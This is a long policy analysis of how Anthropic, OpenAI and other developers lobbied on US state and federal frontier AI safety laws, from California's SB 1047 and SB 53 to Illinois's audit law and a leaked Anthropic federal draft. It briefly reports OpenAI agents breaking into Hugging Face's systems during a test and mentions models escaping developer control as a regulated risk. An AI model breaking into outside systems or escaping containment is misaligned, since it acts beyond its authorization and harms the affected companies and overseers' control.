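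Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53* points out that developers sometimes fell behind on their voluntary commitments, and nobody could penalize them for it. Under SB 53, a large developer that ignores its own framework can be fined. The law also bars developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Anthropic argued that without the law, competition might tempt developers to disclose less.

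Under SB 53, a developer still decides what its framework requires. It can weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law's penalties are also modest, at no more than $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and 30 percent for repeat offenses. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, those limits would have been $50 million and $150 million.

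Anthropic had warned about this weakness a year earlier. In its August 2024 letter, it wrote that transparency alone might let companies announce very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval, and it recommended stronger incentives, such as liability. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, its list of improvements included more detailed disclosure and power for regulators to update the rules, but not liability or the audits that legislators had just removed. Amodei did say in interviews that the bill could have gone further, according to KQED.

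Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. His main objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and reserves most of its duties for companies with high revenue. SB 53's lighter duties, and the weaker opposition that resulted, probably explain why he signed it better than the reasons in his veto message do.

### How New York's RAISE Act came to resemble SB 53

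New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California was still debating SB 53. Like SB 53, the bill required safety plans and incident reports, but it gave developers only 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The Future of Life Institute recorded no position from OpenAI or Anthropic on the original bill. Meta opposed it through several groups, including CCIA and Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies in New York. An industry group with ties to Google also opposed it.

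City & State New York (2025) reported that when the bill reached Governor Kathy Hochul in December, she proposed replacing it with a text nearly identical to SB 53. In her approval message, she said the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). Legislators accepted the California text as a base but negotiated some stronger terms, including the 72-hour deadline and a new office to oversee developers. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul signed the act on December 19 on the understanding that legislators would make these changes in 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

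OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support at the signing and called for federal legislation, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 partly because it feared a patchwork of state laws, and a New York law modeled on California's reduced that problem. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment for the same reason. Once California had acted, a similar law in New York would cost large developers very little more.

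### Standards for auditors

California returned to audits on September 9, 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a commission to set standards for independent evaluators that check AI models or their developers' compliance with safety duties. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

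The two laws establish how to audit an AI system but do not restore the compulsory audits that legislators cut from SB 53, so they are easier for developers to accept than Illinois's audit law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis of SB 813 that industry increasingly supported requirements for independent evaluation, whereas in 2025 legislators dropped such a requirement to reduce opposition. Shared standards could make a later mandate easier to pass, because companies could no longer object that nobody had defined a proper audit.

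### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or part of it, gets the government to regulate in its favor. Marc Andreessen, cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists theory to AI in a 2023 essay. He cast AI executives as bootleggers who would profit if regulation protected them from startups and open-source models. During the fight over SB 1047, his firm and Y Combinator described the bill as a way for market leaders to build a "regulatory moat", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting startups.

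Transformer, a publication on AI policy, answered the first accusation by pointing out that none of the largest technology companies had publicly supported SB 1047, and that all the major developers, including Anthropic, were either lobbying against it or belonged to trade groups that were. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also owned stakes in OpenAI, so they had a financial interest in one of the market leaders themselves. Amodei answered Sacks by pointing out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its requirements. He added that many startups were Anthropic's customers, so it had no reason to harm them.

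The thresholds mostly support Amodei. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second during training and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the computing threshold of 10^26 operations would take 10,000 chips about 290 days and cost around $140 million. Few startups can afford that, and any that did would face only the basic duties until their revenue passed $500 million. A company that builds an app on someone else's model has no duties under the law unless it trains a frontier model of its own. When Newsom signed SB 53, California companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI made most of the highest-performing AI systems, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures*. The law is therefore likely to affect mainly Anthropic and its largest competitors.

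The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, which opposed SB 53, also complained that it spared small developers, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small developers could build powerful models too. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the charge of regulatory capture. If Anthropic had wanted to burden startups, it should have preferred a lower revenue threshold, yet it praised the exemptions for smaller companies.

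Compliance costs are less certain. Anthropic said the burden of SB 1047 was feasible, but it gave no figure and was not a neutral judge. Suppose complying with SB 53 takes 20 employees who each cost $400,000 a year. The total of $8 million would be 1.6 percent of revenue for a company just over the $500 million line, but only 0.08 percent for one with revenue of $10 billion. A fixed cost therefore favors the largest developers over a newcomer that has just crossed the line. But developers were already doing much of the work, so the extra cost is probably lower. It is also likely to be similar for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and in the heater example a firm gained only if the rule cost its rival more than twice as much as it cost the firm itself.

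A more plausible version of the charge concerns open models and applies mainly to SB 1047. A developer that publishes its model cannot monitor users or cut off anyone who misuses it, so liability for misuse would have been riskier for Meta than for Anthropic, which keeps its models closed and can do both. Meta warned that the bill could discourage open releases and leave the market with a handful of models, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). Startups that relied on free models would then have suffered even though the bill did not regulate them. Anthropic's proposal would have kept liability for catastrophes, which fits this version of the charge. But it also tied liability to flaws in a developer's safety plan, and Anthropic did not make its support for SB 53 conditional on restoring liability.

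Anthropic probably gained more in reputation than in market share. It presents itself as a safety company, and supporting a bill that its industry's trade groups opposed made that claim more believable. Philip Morris had hoped that opposition from other tobacco companies would help its reputation in a similar way. The comparison is imperfect, since Anthropic had been calling for some form of regulation before regulation became a serious threat.

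### What the endorsements changed

Anthropic clearly influenced the text of SB 1047. Several of the August amendments, which are on record, closely match the company's requests. Wiener also acknowledged the company's influence, though he had a reason to flatter a company whose support he wanted.

There is much less evidence that Anthropic or Musk won votes. The state Senate passed SB 1047 in May 2024, two months before Anthropic's first letter. In August the Assembly approved it 49 to 15 and the Senate gave final approval 29 to 9, according to the counts first announced in the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Amodei's letter may have made the bill easier for a few legislators to support, but it hardly needed their votes. Neither Amodei nor Musk persuaded the governor, who vetoed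 the bill with a message that did not mention any company by name.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 also came late. The Senate had already passed an early version 37 to 0, an Assembly committee had approved a version stronger than the final one 10 to 0, and the amendments that narrowed the bill were public. Wiener's later praise of Anthropic as a "courageous and steadfast champion" is weak evidence of its influence, because sponsors routinely thank their supporters. His own approach probably mattered more. According to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), he appealed directly to the major developers, worked with Newsom's office and built the bill around the report Newsom had commissioned. With the governor involved and OpenAI and Meta not publicly opposed, SB 53 would probably have become law without Anthropic's endorsement.

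Anthropic's 2024 proposal may have had more influence than its 2025 endorsement. SB 53 matches that proposal in nearly every row of the table except liability. But the resemblance does not prove that Wiener copied it, since the experts' report also recommended transparency and incident reporting, and other companies had objected to the same parts of SB 1047.

OpenAI and Anthropic announced their support for New York's RAISE Act six months after the legislature passed it, so their support cannot have helped it pass. California's SB 53 had more effect in New York than either company's statement, because it gave Governor Hochul a complete, milder law to offer in place of the bill legislators had sent her.

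## AI developers on opposite sides in Illinois and Massachusetts, 2026

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic supported competing bills in Illinois. By the end of May both had endorsed a third, SB 315, which became the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. That summer they split again, over a stricter proposal in Massachusetts.

### Who pays for a catastrophe?

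OpenAI supported SB 3444, a bill mainly about liability for disasters. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that a frontier developer would not have been liable if its model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage, unless the developer had acted intentionally or recklessly. The protection extended to disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In return, the developer had to publish a safety plan, from which it could redact trade secrets, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The bill covered models trained with more than $100 million of computing.

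Suppose a developer carelessly skips a routine test that would have shown its model giving detailed help with a nerve agent, and someone then uses the model to make one. Victims could argue under ordinary negligence law that a reasonably careful company would have run the test. SB 3444 would have required them to show that the developer meant to cause harm or knowingly disregarded the danger. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that this set the bar "very low", because the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores a company's state of mind. Because of the bill's threshold, victims could have sued a careless developer over an accident that injured 90 people but not over one that injured 200.

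SB 3444 limited liability in exchange for a safety plan that it had no means of enforcing. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, called the exchange "pretty indefensible". A legislature might reasonably limit liability if the safety duties were strict.

Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified for Illinois's SB 3444 and warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to Quartz (2026). She wanted a federal framework, and the bill would have lapsed if Congress passed one. Her argument did not support the bill very well, since the bill's liability shield would have made Illinois law inconsistent with California's SB 53, which has no such shield.

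Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That slightly exaggerated the bill's protection, because reckless developers would still have been liable. But the opposition was consistent with Anthropic's position in 2024, when it asked California to keep developers liable if a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe.

Anthropic supported SB 3261, which required developers to publish safety and child protection plans, submit to outside evaluation and report incidents. It defined a catastrophe as death or serious injury to 50 or more people. It also made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. The rules on children would probably have cost OpenAI more than Anthropic, because many more members of the public use ChatGPT than Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason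 to want them.

### How both companies came to support SB 315

Experts told Munis in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. But Illinois legislators clearly meant to pass some AI legislation. That month they held two long hearings on nearly four dozen AI bills. Moore (2026) reports in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* that OpenAI and Anthropic hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital, and took part in private talks.

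The talks produced SB 315, which senators announced on May 13. OpenAI announced its support the same day. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, had earlier sponsored the Senate version of a House bill that Anthropic supported. That earlier bill was stricter and included child protection rules. She said she changed bills because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in the negotiations. It is not clear whose red lines they were, but SB 315 left out the child protection rules, which OpenAI had more reason to resist.

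| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | 100 or more | 50 or more | More than 50 |
| Public safety plan | Yes, but not enforceable | Yes | Yes, with fines |
| Child protection plan | No | Yes | No |
| Outside review | No mandatory audit | Yes | Annual audit from 2028 |
| Liability | Shield for mass harm unless intentional or reckless | Developers liable for serious harm to children | No new liability |

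OpenAI gave up the liability shield and accepted audits. Anthropic gave up the child protection plan and the new liability, but kept a form of outside review. It also had some influence on the final wording. According to *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026), senators amended the bill after hearing from Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a nonprofit that favors regulation. The amendments specified who could conduct audits, stated that the bill created no civil liability, and postponed the main deadline from 2027 to 2028. Any of the four could have asked for the delay.

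OpenAI probably accepted the audits mainly because SB 315 otherwise followed the laws in California and New York. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, said that without federal action such laws were "helping to create a de facto nationwide approach". Schweikert reports that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to aim for this. If Illinois was going to regulate anyway, OpenAI was better off with a familiar law and an audit than with the House bill, which added duties that neither California nor New York imposed. Its support therefore looks like a strategic compromise.

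The audits were also fairly easy to accept because they would not begin for a year and a half and would check duties that OpenAI already had to meet elsewhere. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's state policy, said the law matched safety testing that leading companies already did voluntarily, according to a press report reposted by SoylentNews. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was promoting similar laws in other states, according to the same report.

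Much of the industry still objected, which made OpenAI and Anthropic both dissenting firms in Illinois. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, said the audits broke an understanding that three states would follow the same framework. He also called them an expensive requirement for startups with few or no lawyers. This second complaint was weak, because the audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. TechNet complained that private auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and Apple, opposed the bill for much the same reason.

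The Illinois Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). The House approved it 110 to 0 the following week, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July.

### What an Illinois audit checks

Most of SB 315's duties match those in SB 53, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), though developers have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, as in New York. Large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement from January 1, 2027, and pay fees to cover the cost of administering the law. From January 1, 2028, they must also publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.

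The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. Auditors can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require them to read the documents on its premises and forbid them to take copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. The maximum fines are the same as in New York.

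The auditor mainly checks whether a developer has complied with the law, including its own framework, though some news reports described the audits as safety testing of the models. Suppose a framework calls for extra safeguards only if a model can guide a novice through all ten steps of making a dangerous pathogen, and a new model can help with nine. If the developer ran its test properly and recorded the result, the auditor can report that it complied, without having to say whether the model is safe to release.

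Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, supported SB 315 but called its requirements modest for technology that its developers cannot reliably predict or control. He worried that legislators and companies would treat a low baseline as the permanent standard.

Like California and New York, Illinois lets developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's. But that standard must require audits at least as rigorous as Illinois's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

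### Evaluation every four months in Massachusetts

On July 24, the Massachusetts Senate passed a $575 million economic development bill with AI rules attached, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). Developers disagreed over provisions from an amendment by Senator Rush, printed as the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026). The provisions would require large developers to commission a yearly compliance audit, much like Illinois's, and an independent evaluation of their models at least every 120 days. Both requirements would begin on January 1, 2027.

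The developer would have to publish its own risk report at least every 180 days, covering any internal models much more capable than those it had released. The evaluator would then examine each kind of catastrophic risk, assess how far the models could automate AI research, and state whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions. It would have access to the developer's most capable models as well as its documents. In the pathogen example, the evaluator could test the model and report that nine steps are already too many.

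According to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, the evaluator would publish its findings, but the state could not use them to stop a developer's work. The proposal relies on embarrassment, and perhaps on companies' fear that a court would later ask why they had ignored a published warning.

Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Brian Peters, its head of North American government affairs, said at a Boston event sponsored by the company that AI companies "should not be grading their own homework" (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). He added that the government needed the power to step in when a company's safety claims proved untrue, but the Massachusetts text gives the state little of that power.

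Anthropic also paid for a poll. MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026) reported on July 20, three days before the amendment, that 75 percent of 1,264 registered voters supported the state's AI package and 13 percent opposed it. The specific requirements in its published summary include safety plans, incident reports and fines, but not independent evaluation every four months. The poll is decent evidence that voters wanted some regulation, but almost no evidence of their views on the question on which the companies disagreed.

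The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* drew wider attention to the disagreement in September. Drecksler (2026), in *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations*, reports that OpenAI wrote to legislators on August 18 and 19, asking them to copy Illinois instead, and later said it wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments. Google objected that developers could not know what would count as compliance because no testing standards exist yet.

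Google's objection has some merit. The amendment requires the attorney general to publish standards for evaluators within a year after the act takes effect, so developers could go through about three evaluations before the standards appeared. A later start date would largely solve this problem, as it did in Illinois.

OpenAI's case is weaker. It told Ryan that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks legislators feared. Evaluations would take up employees' time, but the amendment does not require a developer to wait for one before releasing a model. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart. The comparison fairly describes the work involved, but a quick yearly inspection is enough for a car partly because its design has already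 had to meet federal safety standards. AI models have no equivalent standards to meet.

Models also change much faster than cars. Secure AI's policy director, Scott Wisor, told Illinois legislators that model capabilities double every four months. This figure is loose because capability has no single scale, but at that rate models would become eight times as capable between annual audits and twice as capable between evaluations in Massachusetts.

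The proposal's prospects are uncertain. Governor Maura Healey left AI safeguards out of her original economic development bill, and the House has not yet agreed to the Senate's safeguards. Six legislators negotiating a compromise between the two chambers had announced no agreement by mid-November 2026. NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026) reported no real sense of urgency, because they have until January 5, 2027. That deadline is four days after the evaluations are supposed to begin, so a late compromise would probably need a new start date.

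Supporters of the Massachusetts bill are still campaigning for it. Secure AI and the AI safety group Encode back the Senate's text, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Ari Rosenthal, a teacher and activist, has taken a phone booth around the Boston area so that residents can call the negotiators. In Boston 25 News' *Mass. 'Future Booth' gives residents a direct line to lawmakers*, he compared the proposed rules to airbags, which people want even if they love driving.

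### Did Anthropic move its rivals?

The expectation of a law explains OpenAI's change of position in Illinois better than Anthropic's example does. California and New York had already acted, OpenAI's preferred bill was failing, and SB 315 passed almost without opposition. The sponsors also had their own reasons to act. Daniel Didech, who carried SB 315 in the Illinois House, and Barry Finegold, who led the Massachusetts bill in the Senate, both said they would rather leave the subject to Congress but could not wait for it to act.

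Anthropic may have had more effect on what the Illinois law contained. California's legislators had dropped compulsory audits from SB 53, so the common template did not obviously include them. Because Anthropic supported outside review, opponents could not plausibly claim that no leading developer would accept it. But Edly-Allen wanted outside review too, and no public record of the private talks shows who insisted on it.

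OpenAI and Google did not follow Anthropic in Massachusetts, which suggests that its example is not enough to persuade its rivals. This may be because the Massachusetts proposal demands much more, or because the House and the governor have not committed to it and the companies can still hope to defeat it. Two states are too few to tell these explanations apart.

Still, by August OpenAI was asking Massachusetts to adopt annual outside audits, which no state had required before July. Anthropic's support for something stricter probably made those audits look like the moderate choice, though it did not change OpenAI's position on evaluations. If the negotiators drop the evaluations, the Illinois audit could easily become the lasting low standard that Iwry feared.

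## AI developers and federal legislation

AI developers mostly disagreed about how strict safety laws should be at the state level, but in Washington they also disagreed about whether Congress should stop states from passing such laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted a national standard that would replace state rules. Anthropic said it would accept preemption only in exchange for a very strong federal law. In October 2026, however, a leaked draft showed it offering Congress a bill that many of its usual allies thought was too weak to justify preempting state laws.

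### The moratorium on state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's main domestic policy bill, with no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic lobbied members of Congress to vote against the moratorium, which angered White House staff while most AI companies were seeking closer ties with the administration.

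On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition to preemption was weaker than that margin suggests, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted with the majority after a compromise collapsed. Anthropic probably had only a minor influence, since Republican governors and child safety groups had also objected.

That November Trump asked Congress to put preemption in the annual defense bill instead. According to Insurance Journal, Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state laws. But Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called preemption "a subsidy to Big Tech", and hundreds of organizations signed letters against it (Duffy, 2025, *Trump renews effort to block states from regulating AI*). The defense committees also resisted, and in December Republican leaders gave up on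 using the defense bill.

Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. It created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, pointed out that a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. But the administration could pressure states. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's broad 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it with a milder one before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

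The trade group CCIA argues for preemption on economic grounds. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so nearly all of the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Only California's and New York's frontier laws from that year closely resemble the rules Congress later considered, so the count is a poor measure of the burden of frontier safety laws.

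### Three proposals for a federal law

The most detailed proposal in Congress came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). They later split the draft into separate bills and in July introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

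The bill has three levels of duties, which Rep. Trahan's office sets out in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly compliance audit. This level covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years.
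- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed independent evaluator to assess it continuously.

The FRONTIER Act closes a gap in California's SB 53 by counting what a company spends on AI. Most of SB 53's duties depend on revenue, so a company that had spent $2 billion on AI but earned only $100 million would escape them, but it would count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act.

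The bill also requires more of evaluators than Illinois requires of its auditors. Evaluators must judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the earlier pathogen example, an evaluator would have to do more than confirm that the developer had followed its own framework.

An evaluator that does poor work could lose its license, but victims would have little chance of suing it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make licensed evaluators immune from claims over a catastrophe unless they caused death or serious injury through willful misconduct. Developers would get no such immunity, and the bill would leave generally applicable state laws in place.

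The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop developing, releasing or using internally a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable if the secretary made a new finding. The developer could then demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. A violation could cost the developer up to $10 million a day.

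Some supporters wanted the government to be able to act sooner. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent evaluation, welcomed the bill but asked for ways to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said the bill improved on the June draft but still needed critical changes.

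In the Senate, Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated a different bill. They had published no text by mid-September, so its terms come from unnamed people whom Reuters interviewed (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bill would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block an unsafe model, though the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would test the models.

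The table compares both bills with the draft that Anthropic circulated that autumn.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Senate draft, as reported in September | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports, yearly audit | Duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
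| Outside evaluators | Need a Commerce Department license | Unsettled | Register with Commerce, no license |
| Who can block a model | Secretary of Commerce | Federal government, subject to challenge in court | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Liability | General state law remains, but evaluators are largely immune | Effect of the duty of care on lawsuits unclear | State common law remains |
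| State laws displaced | New duties on disclosure, audits and incident reporting | State AI laws, scope unpublished | Disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

### What OpenAI and its rivals asked Congress for

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI urged congressional offices to act, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements. He also promised to support state laws that strengthened "the broader AI safety ecosystem" and to work on global standards even if they slowed progress, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

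OpenAI had preferred federal to state regulation since at least 2024, when it opposed SB 1047. But its call for mandatory rules came two months after its AI agents, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack made some regulation more likely, which gave OpenAI a reason to help shape it. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* reports that OpenAI was the developer most supportive of the Senate talks (Gold and Wu, 2026), and the Senate draft would override state laws. OpenAI's support therefore looks partly like strategic accommodation, though the available evidence does not rule out a sincere change of mind after the attack.

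Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups were skeptical of the Senate talks because they thought the result might let the industry police itself. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report that disagreements with Anthropic had put an agreement among the three senators on hold. If so, Anthropic had enough influence to delay a bill it considered too weak, which makes its own draft more surprising.

CCIA, whose members include several of the largest technology companies, wanted preemption but was wary of the rules that might come with it. When the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome" national framework in March 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, praised its emphasis on American leadership in AI but warned that overly restrictive rules might invite legal challenges. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the FRONTIER Act.

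### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

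According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to issue the order, and the draft would bar every other federal agency and official from suspending a model. The draft would also override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up most of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would leave child safety and civil rights laws in place.

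#### Why safety advocates objected

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act use the same threshold for damage, which critics complained was high, and both took the figures from California law. They differ more in how the government could act. If the Commerce Department discovered that a model was helping someone plan an attack on a power grid, the secretary could use the FRONTIER Act to stop the developer from offering the model that day, and any dispute would come afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could stay available until a judge agreed to stop it.

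A judge can act within hours in an emergency, so the burden of proof may matter more than the extra step of going to court. Nathan Calvin of Encode said Commerce would have to show in detail that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the court would not defer to its judgment. The court would also have to consider how a restriction would harm the developer. Calvin thought the bill would leave people less protected than existing law, partly because he read one provision as stopping states from suspending dangerous models. Zvi Mowshowitz collected these and other reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He feared that Congress would pass preemption before newly elected members took office in January.

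Evaluators were another weak point, because they could certify their own qualifications and developers could choose and pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, warned that evaluators would compete to offer developers the least bothersome checks at the lowest price. Even without payment tied to results, an evaluator that passed every model could expect more customers. Licensing would not remove that incentive, but an evaluator that gave in to it would risk losing its license.

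Bullock was less hostile than most critics. He called the draft "pretty reasonable", credited Anthropic with proposing more than its rivals had, and thought the draft's provisions on evaluators' access to information were better than the FRONTIER Act's. He also pointed out that someone who cared about safety might still want to limit emergency powers, because a president could use them against a company he disliked.

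Anthropic had particular reason to worry about this. According to the Institute for Law and AI, the administration used export controls in June to stop foreign nationals from using one of Anthropic's most advanced models, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. The News International reported in *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* that Anthropic suspended access to two models on June 12 and restored it on July 1. The Pentagon had also banned the company from contracts in February. Requiring a judge's approval would protect Anthropic from an unjustified shutdown, but it would also make a justified one harder.

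#### What Anthropic answered

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded after several days of criticism, in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes at length. Cimino said the draft turned some of Anthropic's published ideas into legislative language but did not include everything the company wanted. He defended a meaningful standard of proof for blocking a model, but agreed that it should not be so high that the government could never block one. He also said it was probably time to reconsider California's figures for the damage threshold.

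Cimino also said the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If so, the draft might not have prevented the June shutdown, which makes the shutdown a weaker reason for the draft's high burden of proof than it first appears.

Cimino's clearest promise was that Anthropic would rewrite the preemption section to show that states kept an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating developers' ability to shut down their models. The company admitted that its wording was "not precise enough", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino also said Anthropic was working on stricter incident reporting, new requirements for evaluators and ways to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. He offered no specific change to the standard for blocking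 a model, one of the critics' main objections.

Some criticism of the draft went too far. Mowshowitz wrote that the Hugging Face attack would not have triggered anything in it, because the attack killed nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage. That is a fair objection to the threshold for blocking a model, but Cimino said the draft required developers to report any model that broke out of containment and gained access to outside systems, which seems to describe that attack.

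#### How the draft compares with Anthropic's June position

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework for federal legislation published in June 2026, Anthropic argued that preemption should be "surgical", displacing state rules only on the safety functions that a federal law covered. It also said that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Yeni Şafak contrasted this statement with the draft in *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

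The draft mostly kept to the scope that Anthropic had described in June, which was common federal standards for disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. The provision on suspending models went beyond that scope, if Calvin read it correctly. The conditions for preempting state law changed more. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, pointed out that the framework opposed preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework's own strongest proposals. He argued that the draft was weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than existing state law, for example on how quickly developers must report incidents.

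The draft counts against Anthropic by Broockman's test of sincerity, because the company asked for less in private than it had in public. Cimino explained the draft as a starting point for members of Congress who would not support a bill without preemption, which is plausible given how Congress works. But a company that opens negotiations with a compromise is likely to end up with something weaker, and the FRONTIER Act already offered those members preemption along with stronger enforcement.

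### Lobbying and election money

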